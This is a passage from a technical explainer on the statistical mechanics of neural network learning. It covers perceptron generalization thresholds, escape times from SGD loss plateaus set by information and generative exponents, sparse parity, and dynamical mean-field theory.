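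Once w₀ is in place, the other weights adjust to it, and their adjustments in turn affect w₀. The total effect of the adjusted system on w₀ therefore includes the influence of w₀ on itself, which the calculation has to subtract.

With that subtraction, the argument turns into a practical algorithm, generalized approximate message passing (GAMP). It keeps an estimate between −1 and 1 for every weight and repeats three operations:

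1. Predict the weighted sum for each example from the current estimates, minus the echo of the previous round.
2. Compare the prediction with the label to see which way the sum should move, and how far.
3. Add up these corrections into a push hᵢ on each weight, and set the new estimate to tanh(hᵢ).

Each round takes little compute, with a number of operations proportional to N × P. In the limit of large N, the overlap after each round follows from applying the two saddle-point equations in turn. The last R gives a new R̂, which gives a new R. Specialists call this state evolution. At α = 1.245, the first round takes R from 0 to 0.48, and later rounds bring it to 0.69, where it stays. GAMP starts at R = 0 and stops at the first stable solution it meets as R increases. It reaches R = 1 only when the poor solution has disappeared, so its threshold is α = 1.49, where metastability ends in the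 replica calculation.

### What the data determine and what an algorithm finds

Between 1.245 and 1.49 examples per weight, the data determine the teacher, but GAMP fails to find it. A search through all 2^N students would succeed but would take far too long. Such an interval is called a statistical-computational gap, or a hard phase. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that beats GAMP there and tend to think that none exists, though this is unproven. Baldassi points out that finding binary weights that fit an arbitrary set of examples is NP-complete, but that result concerns the worst possible examples, and random ones could be easier. Baldassi also wrote that a Bayesian algorithm equivalent to message passing succeeds at 1.245N examples, but state evolution shows that it needs about 1.49N.

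Other training methods need more data still. Horner (1992), in *Dynamics of learning and generalization in a binary perceptron model*, analyzed simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer steps that raise the training error as an artificial temperature falls. Below 1.58 examples per weight, the search froze into states with errors on both training examples and new inputs. Above 1.58, it found the teacher. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) also uses a binary perceptron as the teacher, but applies stochastic gradient descent to the probabilities of the weights, which can vary continuously, rather than to the weights themselves. Generalization became perfect at about 1.7 examples per weight, through a continuous transition instead of a jump. Whether the error jumps, and at what amount of data, therefore depends partly on the training method.

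The entropy curve describes equilibrium, meaning an average over all students that fit the examples, so it can't explain how long a particular algorithm takes to find one. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) models training as a noisy process that has reached equilibrium at some temperature T. According to *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, the typical overlap in the limit of strong noise minimizes α · error − T · entropy, and the jump still occurs. Gradient descent on a real network may never reach equilibrium, and it can stall on a loss plateau that doesn't appear in the equilibrium calculation.

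Unlike the error in the usual plots of emergent abilities, the perceptron's error is also well below chance level long before the jump. A small change to the rule removes this early progress. In the "symmetric door" studied by Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, the label depends only on whether the absolute value of the weighted sum exceeds a cutoff. With the cutoff set so that both labels are equally common, the best achievable performance goes straight from guessing to perfect at exactly one example per weight. GAMP does no better than guessing until 1.36 examples per weight and becomes perfect at about 1.57. An ordinary neural network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, from far more examples. Its scores alone could easily lead someone to conclude that the data held nothing to learn.

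### Continuous weights and hidden units

If the weights can take any real value, the jump disappears. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that the error then falls smoothly, in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Roughly, the volume of students at a small angle θ from the teacher scales as θ^N, and a fraction of about exp(−αNθ/π) of them fits all the examples. The product is largest at θ = π/α, which gives an error of 1/α. More data therefore moves the typical student gradually closer to the teacher, because no range of angles in between is empty of students. In a perceptron where some weights are zero and the rest Gaussian, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues found no transition and no hard phase, and standard logistic regression came very close to the optimum.

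Continuous weights can produce jumps too. Schwarze and Hertz (1993), in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, studied networks with many hidden units that vote on the answer. When the number of examples was proportional to the number of weights, the error dropped discontinuously for both continuous and binary weights. Unlike a single perceptron, these networks have hidden units that can all learn the same rough approximation of the rule at first and later specialize, each matching a different unit of the teacher.

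### What is proved, and for which networks

Extending the calculation from whole-number n to n = 0 is still a heuristic step, and so is assuming replica symmetry. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved the final formula without relying on either, for a broad class called generalized linear models, in which each output depends on one weighted sum of the inputs. Their theorem covers the average of ln Z, the overlap and the best achievable error, and state evolution for GAMP also has a proof. The conditions are strict: the entries of the inputs must be independent random numbers, and the student must have the correct form of the rule and the correct distribution of weights. The researchers evaluated the integrals numerically, without formal bounds on the numerical error.

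Multilayer networks are harder to solve. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends the replica method to networks whose hidden layers are about as wide as the input and that have about as many training examples as weights. With d inputs, the control parameter is the number of examples divided by d². In a network with one hidden layer, the optimal student passes through two phases. With few examples, it learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher without distinguishing the teacher's hidden units. Past a critical number of examples, its hidden units begin to align with individual units of the teacher. If the units differ in how much they affect the output, those with a large effect align first. If their effects are all equal, they align together. In deeper networks, the layers nearest the input need the least data.

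This theory also predicts states where training can get stuck. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues tested it on networks with one or two hidden layers, using Monte Carlo sampling, a message-passing algorithm and Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. For some teachers, especially those whose output weights take only a few discrete values, the algorithms stayed in an unspecialized state even though a better one existed. The researchers argue that for many teachers, the time needed to specialize grows exponentially with d.

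The formulas assume that the outputs of randomly chosen compatible students are jointly Gaussian, which is unproved but supported by simulations. For three or more hidden layers, they also require a restricted class of activation functions that excludes the standard ones. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues argue that their setting resembles language models in that developers also increase data and parameters in proportion. The resemblance is loose, because the calculation has no attention layers and does not describe the course of training.

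*Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (Troiani, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studies attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. Teacher and student each have two attention layers, and the inputs are pairs of random tokens with D components each. Below about 0.14 examples per component, GAMP learns neither layer and its error stays flat. Between 0.14 and 0.79 it learns part of the second layer, and above 0.79 it learns the first layer too. Starting GAMP with a strong hint about the answer didn't change the result, which suggests that there is no hard phase in this case. The formula for the best achievable error is proven if the underlying optimization problem has a single solution, but the absence of a hard phase is a numerical observation.

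With 15 examples per component, stochastic gradient descent on the same teacher also learned the second layer before the first during training. But when Troiani and colleagues trained a small transformer on real text to classify questions, the first attention layer settled before the second.

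## Loss plateaus and escape times in stochastic gradient descent

The perceptron's jump comes from adding training examples. A network can also jump during a single training run, after a long plateau on which the loss hardly changes. For some simple targets, mathematicians can calculate the escape time, which is how long training takes to leave the plateau. It depends on how much signal the gradient carries near a random starting point, and it can differ by a factor of thousands between two targets that look almost alike.

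### One hidden direction

Suppose that each input x consists of d independent random numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution, and that the label depends only on the component of x along one hidden direction w*:

y = f(z), where z = w*₁x₁ + w*₂x₂ + … + w*_d x_d

Statisticians call this a single-index target. The student is one neuron with weights w that outputs f(w·x), so it has the right function and only has to learn the direction. Both w and w* have length 1. The order parameter is again the overlap, now written m, the inner product of w and w*. A random w has an overlap of about 1/√d, because its squared components along d perpendicular directions add up to 1. In 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01.

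Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, calculate the average loss at a given overlap. They write f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family that begins with z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. Each polynomial contributes its own power of m:

average squared error = 2u₁²(1 − m) + 2u₂²(1 − m²) + 2u₃²(1 − m³) + …

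The coefficient u_j measures the contribution of the degree-j polynomial to f. At m = 0.01, m² is 0.0001 and m³ is 0.000001, so the lowest degree with a nonzero coefficient supplies nearly all of the signal. This degree is called the information exponent, k. The function z³ has k = 1 because it equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, which includes the linear term 3z. Removing that term leaves z³ − 3z, which has k = 3.

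Gradient descent changes m in proportion to the slope of the loss, which near the start is proportional to m^(k−1):

dm/dt = c · m^(k−1)

Here c is a constant that depends on f. Starting from m₀ = 1/√d, the solutions are:

- For k = 1, m = m₀ + ct. The overlap grows at a steady rate and there is no plateau.
- For k = 2, m = m₀ · e^(ct). The overlap reaches 1 after a time of ln(d)/(2c).
- For k above 2, the time to reach overlap m is (1/m₀^(k−2) − 1/m^(k−2)) / (c(k − 2)). For m near 1, this is about d^((k−2)/2) / (c(k − 2)).

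For k = 3, a run that starts with negative m drifts up toward zero and stalls there, so the calculation applies only to the half of random starts with positive m. The table gives the times for d = 10,000 and c = 1, splitting each run at m = 0.5. If the target is a single Hermite polynomial, the loss has completed 25% of its fall by that point for k = 2 and 6% for k = 4.

| Information exponent | Wait until m = 0.5 | Fall from m = 0.5 to 1 | Fall as share of total |
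|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 51% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 0.7 | 15% |
| 3 | 98 | 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4,998 | 1.5 | 0.03% |

The totals are about 1, 5, 100 and 5,000 time units. The fall itself takes about as long for every k, so what makes the drop look sudden is the length of the wait. (The full equation has another factor that slows the last approach to m = 1, but this doesn't depend on d.)

In a million dimensions, the share of the run taken up by the fall shrinks to 10% for k = 2, 0.1% for k = 3 and 0.0003% for k = 4. This share shrinks as 1/log d for k = 2 and as a power of d for k = 3 and k = 4. A target with k = 2 therefore has a plateau, but its loss curve would look fairly gradual at any realistic size.

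The escape time also depends on the random starting point. For k = 3 it is roughly 1/m₀, so a run that starts at an overlap of 0.02 instead of 0.01 escapes in half the time. In simulations by Ben Arous and colleagues, repeated runs from random starts followed visibly different paths across the plateau, while runs that started at an overlap of 0.5 stayed close together.

### From time to training examples

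One-pass gradient descent uses a new example at every step. If the step size is δ/d, one unit of time takes d/δ examples. With δ fixed, the escape would take about d examples for k = 1, d log d for k = 2 and d^(k/2) for larger k.

The last figure is too optimistic because it ignores noise. A gradient from one example points mostly in a random direction, and it moves the overlap up or down by about δ/d. Over T steps these random moves add up to about δ√T/d. If that exceeds the initial overlap of 1/√d, the noise can wipe out the small lead that the signal has to build on. The step size must therefore satisfy

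δ ≤ √(d/T)

For online stochastic gradient descent in d dimensions, escaping the plateau takes T = d^(k/2)/δ steps, where k is the information exponent of the loss and δ sets the step size. The largest allowed δ gives T = d^(k−1). For k = 3 and d = 10,000, that δ is about 0.01, and escape takes 100 million examples, one per step. For k = 4, it takes about a trillion. Ben Arous and colleagues prove these scalings up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that for k ≥ 2, the fraction of the data that training uses after the escape shrinks to zero as d grows.

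They illustrated the difference with 3,000 dimensions and 90 million examples, training on the same inputs with z³, z² and z³ − 3z as target functions. With z³ − 3z, training stayed on the plateau for almost all of the data. When they started training at an overlap of 0.5 instead, it converged within 1.5 million examples.

These proofs keep the weights at length 1 and the steps small, which ordinary training does not do. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, prove a lower bound of about d^(k−1) examples for k of 2 or more without either restriction. Their argument compares training with a random walk. While the weights are nearly orthogonal to the hidden direction, each update is close to a random step, so the component along that direction grows no faster than along any other. The bound also covers deep networks if the input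 dimension is much larger than the width of the first layer and rare, huge gradients don't dominate. Barzilai and Shamir prove the gradient condition for two-layer networks but have to assume it for deeper ones.

A plateau can be long even when the information exponent is low. Barzilai and Shamir also consider labels that oscillate rapidly along the hidden direction, as sin(u·x) does when u has length √d. This target has k = 1, but its average gradient is exponentially small. A two-layer network makes almost no progress on it for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps, even if the network's neurons compute sines.

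Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) show in *Online Learning and Information Exponents* that averaging the gradient over a batch shortens the plateau in proportion to the batch size, up to batches of about d^(k/2) examples. For k = 3 and d = 10,000, batches of a million examples shorten it from 100 million steps to about 100. Even larger batches use more data without saving steps, unless one changes the loss function. A plot of loss against steps can therefore show a long or short plateau for the same target and the same total amount of data.

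### Staircases of several directions

A multi-index target depends on a few hidden directions instead of one. How long it takes to learn depends on whether the easy directions help with the hard ones. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of d random bits, each +1 or −1, of which only four matter:

staircase: z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

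single product: z₁z₂z₃z₄

The four relevant bits among the d inputs are not specified in advance. On the staircase, the network learns z₁ quickly because z₁ alone correlates with the label. Once it has learned z₁, the term z₁z₂ provides a signal for z₂, then z₁z₂z₃ provides one for z₃, and so on. Learning the whole function takes about d steps. With the single product, no individual bit correlates with the label, so the network must align with all four bits at once, which takes about d³ steps. Methods with fixed features need at least about d⁴ examples for either function.

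Leap complexity generalizes the information exponent. A target's leap is the largest number of new variables that any term adds when the terms are ordered to introduce variables as gradually as possible. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇, the leap is 4, because the last term adds z₄ to z₇. With Gaussian inputs, a variable counts as many times as the degree of its Hermite polynomial, so a single-index target has a leap equal to its information exponent. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a target with leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps to learn when L is 2 or more, and about d steps when L = 1.

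On the way, training passes through a series of plateaus. Each lies near a saddle, a point where the average gradient vanishes although the loss can still fall in some direction. Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on 100 bits, with a target whose four terms had 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, each term containing all the variables of the one before. The test error fell in four separate drops, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. (In a sum of many unrelated targets, the drops can blur into a smooth curve.)

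Their proof covers less than the conjecture. It applies to certain polynomials of Gaussian inputs, with layers trained one at a time and weights limited in size. It is an open theoretical question whether training still moves from saddle to saddle when a large leap comes before a small one.

The staircase result means that the time needed to learn a hard skill depends on what else the labels contain. A product of six bits takes about d⁵ steps to learn on its own. Adding the product of the first three bits to the label reduces this to about d² steps, even though it arguably makes the target more complicated.

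The lowest degree alone can also be misleading. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (Ren and Lee, 2025) studies a target that is a sum of P single-index functions along perpendicular directions, each with a term of degree 2 and further terms of degree L or more. The degree-2 terms reveal the P-dimensional space that contains the directions, but not the individual directions. The network then uses the higher-degree terms to find each direction within that space, searching only P dimensions instead of all d input dimensions. This takes about d · P^(L−1) examples in total, whereas using the higher-degree terms alone would take about P · d^(L−1).

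### Sparse parity and hidden progress

Sparse parity is the general form of the single product. Each input has n random bits of ±1, and the label is the product of k of them. Flipping any one of these k bits flips the label, so a learner that uses only k − 1 of them is right 50% of the time, the same as one that uses none. No single bit correlates with the label.

The obstacle is the search for the right set, since few examples are needed to identify it. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 20 examples usually leave only the right one. With k = 6 there are 15.9 million sets, which makes the search about 800 times as long, but 30 examples are enough. If the labels contain no noise, Gaussian elimination avoids the search by treating each example as a linear equation. A small amount of noise breaks this method, and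 computer scientists believe that the time needed then grows as a power of n whose exponent is proportional to k. Theorists have proved that algorithms that use only noisy averages over the data, a standard proxy for gradient descent, need on the order of n^k queries.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary networks come fairly close to this limit. They trained 15 network designs on problems with up to 30 bits, of which 2 to 4 were relevant. With a suitable learning rate, every design learned the parity perfectly within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. Small transformers succeeded too, though only with larger batches. In most designs, the error stayed at 50% for a long time and then dropped rapidly.

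Such a curve could come from blind search, in which the network wanders until it hits on the right bits. Several of the observations contradict this:

- A blind search is most likely to succeed at the very start. Over a million trials, none did.
- The escape time depended mainly on the initial weights. Rerunning from the same weights with different data gave similar times.
- A wider network would amount to many searches in parallel, but beyond a certain width the escape time stopped falling.

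Suppose the label y is the product of k relevant bits, each +1 or −1. For one neuron, the gradient for the weight on bit i depends on the average of y · xᵢ over the inputs that switch the neuron on. If bit i is relevant, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels that bit, since xᵢ² = 1, and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. A neuron that switches on when most bits are +1 correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits, so the gradient is slightly larger for relevant weights than for irrelevant ones.

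For this neuron and even k, the difference is of order n^(−(k−1)/2). With 4 relevant bits among 100, it is around 0.001, and detecting it takes on the order of a million examples. Gradient descent adds up these small differences step by step.

Barak and colleagues observed the accumulation directly by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which rose steadily while loss and accuracy were flat. A forecast based only on loss and accuracy would miss it. Researchers can compute this measure without knowing which bits are relevant, but using it to predict the escape time for an unfamiliar task would require some idea of how far the weights must move.

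Barak and colleagues solved the whole course of training for an idealized network that multiplies k weighted sums. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1, so if the weights start equal, each follows dw/dt = w^(k−1). This is also the equation for a single hidden direction with information exponent k. As a result, with three or more relevant bits, the network spends nearly all of its training time with an error of at least 49%.

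The plateau depends on the network design as well as the parity task. In two of the 15 designs, wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the k-th power, the error fell at a steady rate from the start.

### Other training methods, other escape times

The information exponent describes what one-pass training with squared error can detect. The gradient of this loss is (output − y) times the slope of the output, so it is linear in y. Training therefore depends on y only through averages of y times some function of x. Averages that involve y² or y³ may contain a much stronger signal.

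The earlier example, y = z³ − 3z, has k = 3 and no correlation with z. Its cube does correlate with z, because y has the same sign as z when |z| is above 1.73, and cubing gives these extreme values more weight. The generative exponent, k*, is the lowest information exponent that transforming the label can produce. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues introduced it in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024). They proved that two broad classes of efficient algorithms need at least about d^(k*/2) examples when k* exceeds 2 (for one class, the proof rests on a standard conjecture), and they gave an algorithm that reaches this limit. An exhaustive search needs only about d examples. This is a statistical-computational gap like the binary perceptron's, except that the ratio between the two sample sizes grows as a power of d.

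For many targets k* is far below k. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, show that it is at most 2 for every polynomial, and that a network can benefit from this without anyone transforming the labels. It only has to take two gradient steps on each example:

1. The first step moves the weights along the input x by an amount that depends on y.
2. When the network processes the same x again, the neuron's weighted sum has shifted by an amount proportional to y and to the squared length of x, which is about d. Even a tiny first step therefore has a noticeable effect.
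3. The neuron's nonlinear response to the shifted sum produces terms in y², y³ and so on, and the second gradient contains them.

With this change, learning z³ − 3z takes about d examples instead of d², and learning the degree-4 Hermite polynomial takes about d log d instead of d³. Arnaboldi and colleagues expect a similar effect when examples recur in later passes over a dataset, since the weights should retain a trace of the first encounter. Some targets remain hard, such as the sign of z₁z₂z₃, a Gaussian version of 3-bit parity. In simulations, adding a degree-2 term in z₁ to that target restored a staircase, and the network then learned all three directions quickly.

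Repetition helps only if the steps are large enough. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, analyze this for batch reuse and for a variant they call alternating SGD. For each example, the variant first updates the neuron's output weight with learning rate η, then uses the new value to update the input weights. This adds a term in y², proportional to η, to the input-weight update. For z³ − 3z, the number of examples needed is the smaller of d² and d/η², so the extra term helps only when η exceeds 1/√d, and it helps more as η grows.

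The table compares training methods on z³ − 3z in 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Smoothed gradients, which Tsiolis and colleagues cite from earlier work, are the best possible method that uses y only as a multiplier.

| Training method | Examples until escape |
|---|---|
| One pass, ordinary gradient | 100,000,000 |
| One pass, smoothed gradient | 1,000,000 |
| Alternating SGD, η = 0.01 | 100,000,000 |
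| Alternating SGD, η = 0.1 | 1,000,000 |
| Alternating SGD, η = 1 | 10,000 |
| Two steps on each example | 10,000 |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* that a two-layer network can learn most polynomial targets with several hidden directions from only slightly more than d examples, if it reuses them. The first layer has to train long enough to reduce the noise in its weights, but stop before all the neurons line up with the strongest direction and lose the others. The learning rate also has to be moderately large. The theorem applies when the layers are trained one after the other, and it excludes targets that the network could learn only as a staircase even after a transformation of the labels.

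A predicted threshold therefore applies only to a particular task and training method. Extrapolating the plateau of z³ − 3z from one-pass runs to a run that repeats its data could give an answer that is wrong by a factor of 10,000, even with the same network, target and scoring rule. The lower bounds also depend on the training method. Barzilai and Shamir's theorem covers a wide range of architectures, but they note that reusing batches or transforming the labels can beat its bound. Large language models often train on large batches in a single pass, which is closer to the slow rows of the table. A forecast based on their past plateaus has to assume that developers will keep the batch size, learning rate and number of passes roughly the same.

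## Dynamical mean-field theory and how the three methods are learned

The escape times for a single hidden direction came from tracking one number, the overlap. A network with a few hidden units needs a few more overlaps, but the equations for one-pass training still involve only these overlaps. This approach stops working when training reuses its data or when the network is very wide. Physicists then use dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), which replaces the short list of overlaps with functions of two training times.

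### Closed equations for one-pass training

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, solved one-pass training for two-layer networks. The student's hidden units have weight vectors J₁, J₂, …, and the teacher's have B₁, B₂, …. For an input x with d independent Gaussian components, the weighted sums are aᵢ = Jᵢ·x in the student and bₙ = Bₙ·x in the teacher. The student's output is the sum of g(aᵢ) over its hidden units, and the teacher's is the sum of g(bₙ), where g is the activation function. One gradient step moves Jᵢ by (η/d)·δᵢ·x, where η is the learning rate and δᵢ is the error (teacher's output minus student's) times the slope g′(aᵢ).

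The order parameters are the inner products Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ between student and teacher units, and Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ·Jₖ among student units. Because x is new at every step, it is independent of the current weights, so all the weighted sums are jointly Gaussian. Their covariances are R, Q and the teacher's own fixed inner products. Any average over x is therefore a function of R and Q. Multiplying the gradient step by Bₙ or Jₖ gives the update rules that *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* writes out:

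dRᵢₙ/dt = η⟨δᵢbₙ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dt = η⟨δᵢaₖ + δₖaᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδₖ⟩

Here t is the number of steps divided by d, and ⟨ ⟩ is an average over inputs. When the student and teacher each have two hidden units, there are seven equations, whatever d is. *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* notes that the solution becomes exact as d grows. The η² term is the noise from training on one example at a time.

The solutions of these equations also have plateaus. Student units that start with nearly equal overlaps stay nearly equal for a long time, until the small differences between them grow large enough for each unit to align with a different teacher unit.

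If the same x is used again, the earlier step has already shifted aᵢ by an amount that depends on the label, so aᵢ is no longer Gaussian. *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets* (Coolen and Saad, 2000) shows that when the training set's size is proportional to the input dimension, training behaves like a spin glass, a magnet with fixed random couplings between its spins. The training examples act as the couplings.

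Another problem with wide networks is the number of overlaps to follow, which is about 1.5 million if student and teacher both have 1,000 hidden units. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) covers one-pass training of such networks, but only with fixed output weights.

### One weight in place of many

When one removes a variable from a set of equations, its influence comes back as memory and noise. Take the loss ½kw² + gwv + ½cv², which has just two weights, w and v. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, gives dw/dt = −kw − gv and dv/dt = −cv − gw. Solving the second equation for v and substituting the answer into the first gives

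dw/dt = −k·w(t) + g² ∫₀ᵗ e^(−c(t−s)) w(s) ds − g·v(0)·e^(−ct)

The integral appears because w has affected v all along, and v later affects w. The last term looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know v(0).

Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics*, do the same for a perceptron with N weights and αN training examples, removing N − 1 weights at once. Their derivation is a cavity argument applied to whole training runs:

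1. Take out one weight w and let the others train without it.
2. Put it back. It changes each example's weighted sum by only about 1/√N, so the other weights respond in proportion to the past values of w.
3. Substitute their response into the equation for w. Sums over many examples then turn into averages.

The result is an equation for one representative weight:

dw/dt = −k(t)·w(t) + ∫₀ᵗ Γ(t,s)·w(s) ds + F(t)

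- **k(t)** is a restoring force. It combines the average curvature of the loss with whatever is needed to keep the weight vector at a fixed length.
- **Γ(t,s)** is the memory kernel. It is a response function, meaning that it measures how a small push at time s changes the gradient at a later time t.
- **F(t)** is Gaussian noise. Its correlation function M(t,s) = ⟨F(t)F(s)⟩ is nonzero for different times, so the noise has memory too.

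Gradient flow has no randomness after initialization. F represents all the weights that the derivation removed. If a teacher supplies the labels, the equation gains a term along the teacher's weight.

M and Γ are not known in advance, because they depend on how training goes. Let u be the weighted sum on a typical training example, and ℓ′(u) the slope of the loss there. Then

M(t,s) = α⟨ℓ′(u(t))·ℓ′(u(s))⟩

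Γ(t,s) = −α⟨∂ℓ′(u(t))/∂h(s)⟩

where h(s) is a small amount added to u inside the loss at time s. The sum u follows the same equation as w with one extra term, −ℓ′(u), which is the example's direct effect on its own weighted sum. This is where the reuse of data enters.

In practice, a program starts from a guess for M and Γ, simulates many random paths of u, computes the averages, blends them into the guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Bonnaire and colleagues compare this circularity to the mean-field equation for a magnet, in which the magnetization also appears on both sides.

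The theory also connects training on reused data with one-pass training. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) shows that the equations become much simpler when examples greatly outnumber dimensions, and uses this limit to make the connection. When the number of examples is proportional to d, the generative exponent, rather than the information exponent, determines what repeated passes can learn. Tsiolis and colleagues recount that a DMFT argument also led to the finding that taking two steps on the same example makes more targets learnable.

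### Wide networks that learn features

In the perceptron calculation, the data are random. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, average over the random initial weights instead, so their theory applies to any dataset. They take the width to infinity while holding the number of examples and the training time fixed.

The order parameters are two kernels for each layer, a feature kernel and a gradient kernel. Each entry of the feature kernel is the product of a neuron's activity on one example at one time and its activity on another example at another time, averaged over the layer's neurons. The gradient kernel is the same average for the gradients that flow backward through the network. Given the kernels, every neuron in a layer is an independent draw from one random process, and averaging over the draws must return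 the same kernels. A parameter γ₀ sets how much the features change during training, and γ₀ = 0 is the lazy regime.

One special case shows how feature learning produces a sudden drop. For a two-layer linear network whose training inputs are mutually perpendicular, the remaining error Δ on a target of size y follows

dΔ/dt = −2√(1 + γ₀²(y − Δ)²) · Δ

With y = 1 and γ₀ near zero, this is an exponential decay, and the first 10% of the drop takes 5% of the time needed for the first 90%. At γ₀ = 100, it takes 41%. The curve is now S-shaped, with a slow start, even though the network, data and scoring are the same.

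For nonlinear networks, the equations must be solved numerically. Bordelon and Pehlevan compared the numerical solution with a network trained on 10 images, and the predicted feature kernels matched almost perfectly once the network was about 500 neurons wide. They also trained convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels to tell boats from planes. Networks with the same γ₀ had nearly the same loss curves, as the theory predicts.

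### Learning first, overfitting later

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, use DMFT to ask when a network starts to memorize noise. Their network has m hidden units and trains repeatedly on n noisy examples in d dimensions, with labels that depend on one hidden direction. They keep n/(md) fixed as the network grows. If the output weights start small, training goes through three stages:

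- At times of order 1, the network finds the hidden direction, and the errors on training and test data fall together.
- Between 1 and m, the training error creeps down and the test error stays roughly constant.
- From times of order m, the output weights grow to about √m and the network fits the noise. Training error goes to zero, test error rises, and the overlap with the hidden direction shrinks to about 1/√m. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning".

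A wider network therefore overfits later if the data grow in proportion. The best time to stop training is at the end of the first stage.

They also trained on pure-noise labels, and in this case the training error plateaus. With m hidden units, the weights begin to change noticeably at times of order √m, but the error doesn't fall until times of order m. For 10,000 hidden units, these times are 100 and 10,000, up to constants. The error then closely follows the size of the output weights and reaches zero when that size crosses a threshold that can be calculated from the theory. Someone tracking the output weights could therefore predict the drop long before it appeared in the loss.

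*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) has since applied DMFT to pretraining with repeated passes over a fixed dataset. It reports that averaging several models reduces the damage late in training. Its solvable model has fixed random features, so it can't describe how a model learns new features.

### Proofs and computing costs

Celentano, Cheng and Montanari proved in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data* (2021) that, for a broad class of training methods on random data, a typical weight follows the one-variable process as the number of examples and the dimension grow together. The proof covers a fixed length of training time.

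The results on neural networks are less firmly established. Bordelon and Pehlevan describe their derivation as not entirely rigorous. Montanari and Urbani replace the network's errors with Gaussian random functions that have the same mean and covariance, then analyze the resulting equations heuristically. Their predictions agree well with simulations of real two-layer networks. Without the approximation, they prove only that the gap between test and training error stays small up to times well below m^(1/4), where m is the number of hidden units. For 10,000 hidden units, m^(1/4) is 10, whereas the heuristic analysis predicts overfitting at times of order 10,000.

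*Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* (2023) calls the complexity of the equations arguably the method's main drawback. Bordelon and Pehlevan's solver takes on the order of P³T³ operations for P examples and T time steps, while training a network of width N takes on the order of N²PT. With 100 examples, 1,000 steps and a width of 1,000, solving the theory takes about 10,000 times as many operations as running the experiment it predicts. Montanari and Urbani's Gaussian version takes less computation because a program can step the equations forward in time instead of repeatedly guessing the solution. If all hidden units start with equal output weights, the number of unknown functions also doesn't grow with the number of hidden units, m.

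### Which method answers which question

The binary perceptron shows how the replica, cavity and dynamical methods divide the work.

| Method | Question | Examples per weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | Do the data determine the teacher? | 1.245 |
| Cavity, run as message passing | Does a fast algorithm find the teacher? | 1.49 |
| Dynamical | Does a given training method find it, and when? | 1.58 (Horner's simulated annealing) |

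The division isn't strict, since the cavity argument also reproduces the replica equations. But a threshold from one row can't be used in place of one from another. Bonnaire and colleagues describe a similar ordering for finding a hidden direction in a noisy matrix and a noisy tensor (an array with more than two indices). Gradient flow needs a stronger signal than message passing. Yet it succeeds while the loss still has exponentially many bad minima, so even a complete list of the minima would have given the wrong threshold for gradient flow.

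### Learning the methods

All three rest on a small amount of mathematics:

- **Gaussian integrals**, especially E[e^(az)] = e^(a²/2) and E[z·f(z)] = E[f′(z)] for a standard Gaussian z.
- **Saddle points**, the large-N approximation behind the replica formula.
- **Concentration**, which explains why an average over N weak influences fluctuates by only about 1/√N, so that an overlap can count as a fixed number.
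- **Hermite polynomials**: for two Gaussians with correlation m, the average product of their degree-j polynomials is j!·m^j, which gives the powers of m in the single-index loss.
- **Stochastic processes**, mainly Gaussian processes and linear equations with noise.

It helps to check every formula against a simulation, in roughly this order:

1. Solve m = tanh(m/T) for a magnet in which every spin interacts equally with all the others, and simulate 1,000 spins. Magnetization should appear below T = 1.
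2. Redo the rough count for the binary perceptron (1.448), then the replica calculation (1.245). With up to about 23 weights, a program can test every possible student. The jump will be rounded, so compare several sizes.
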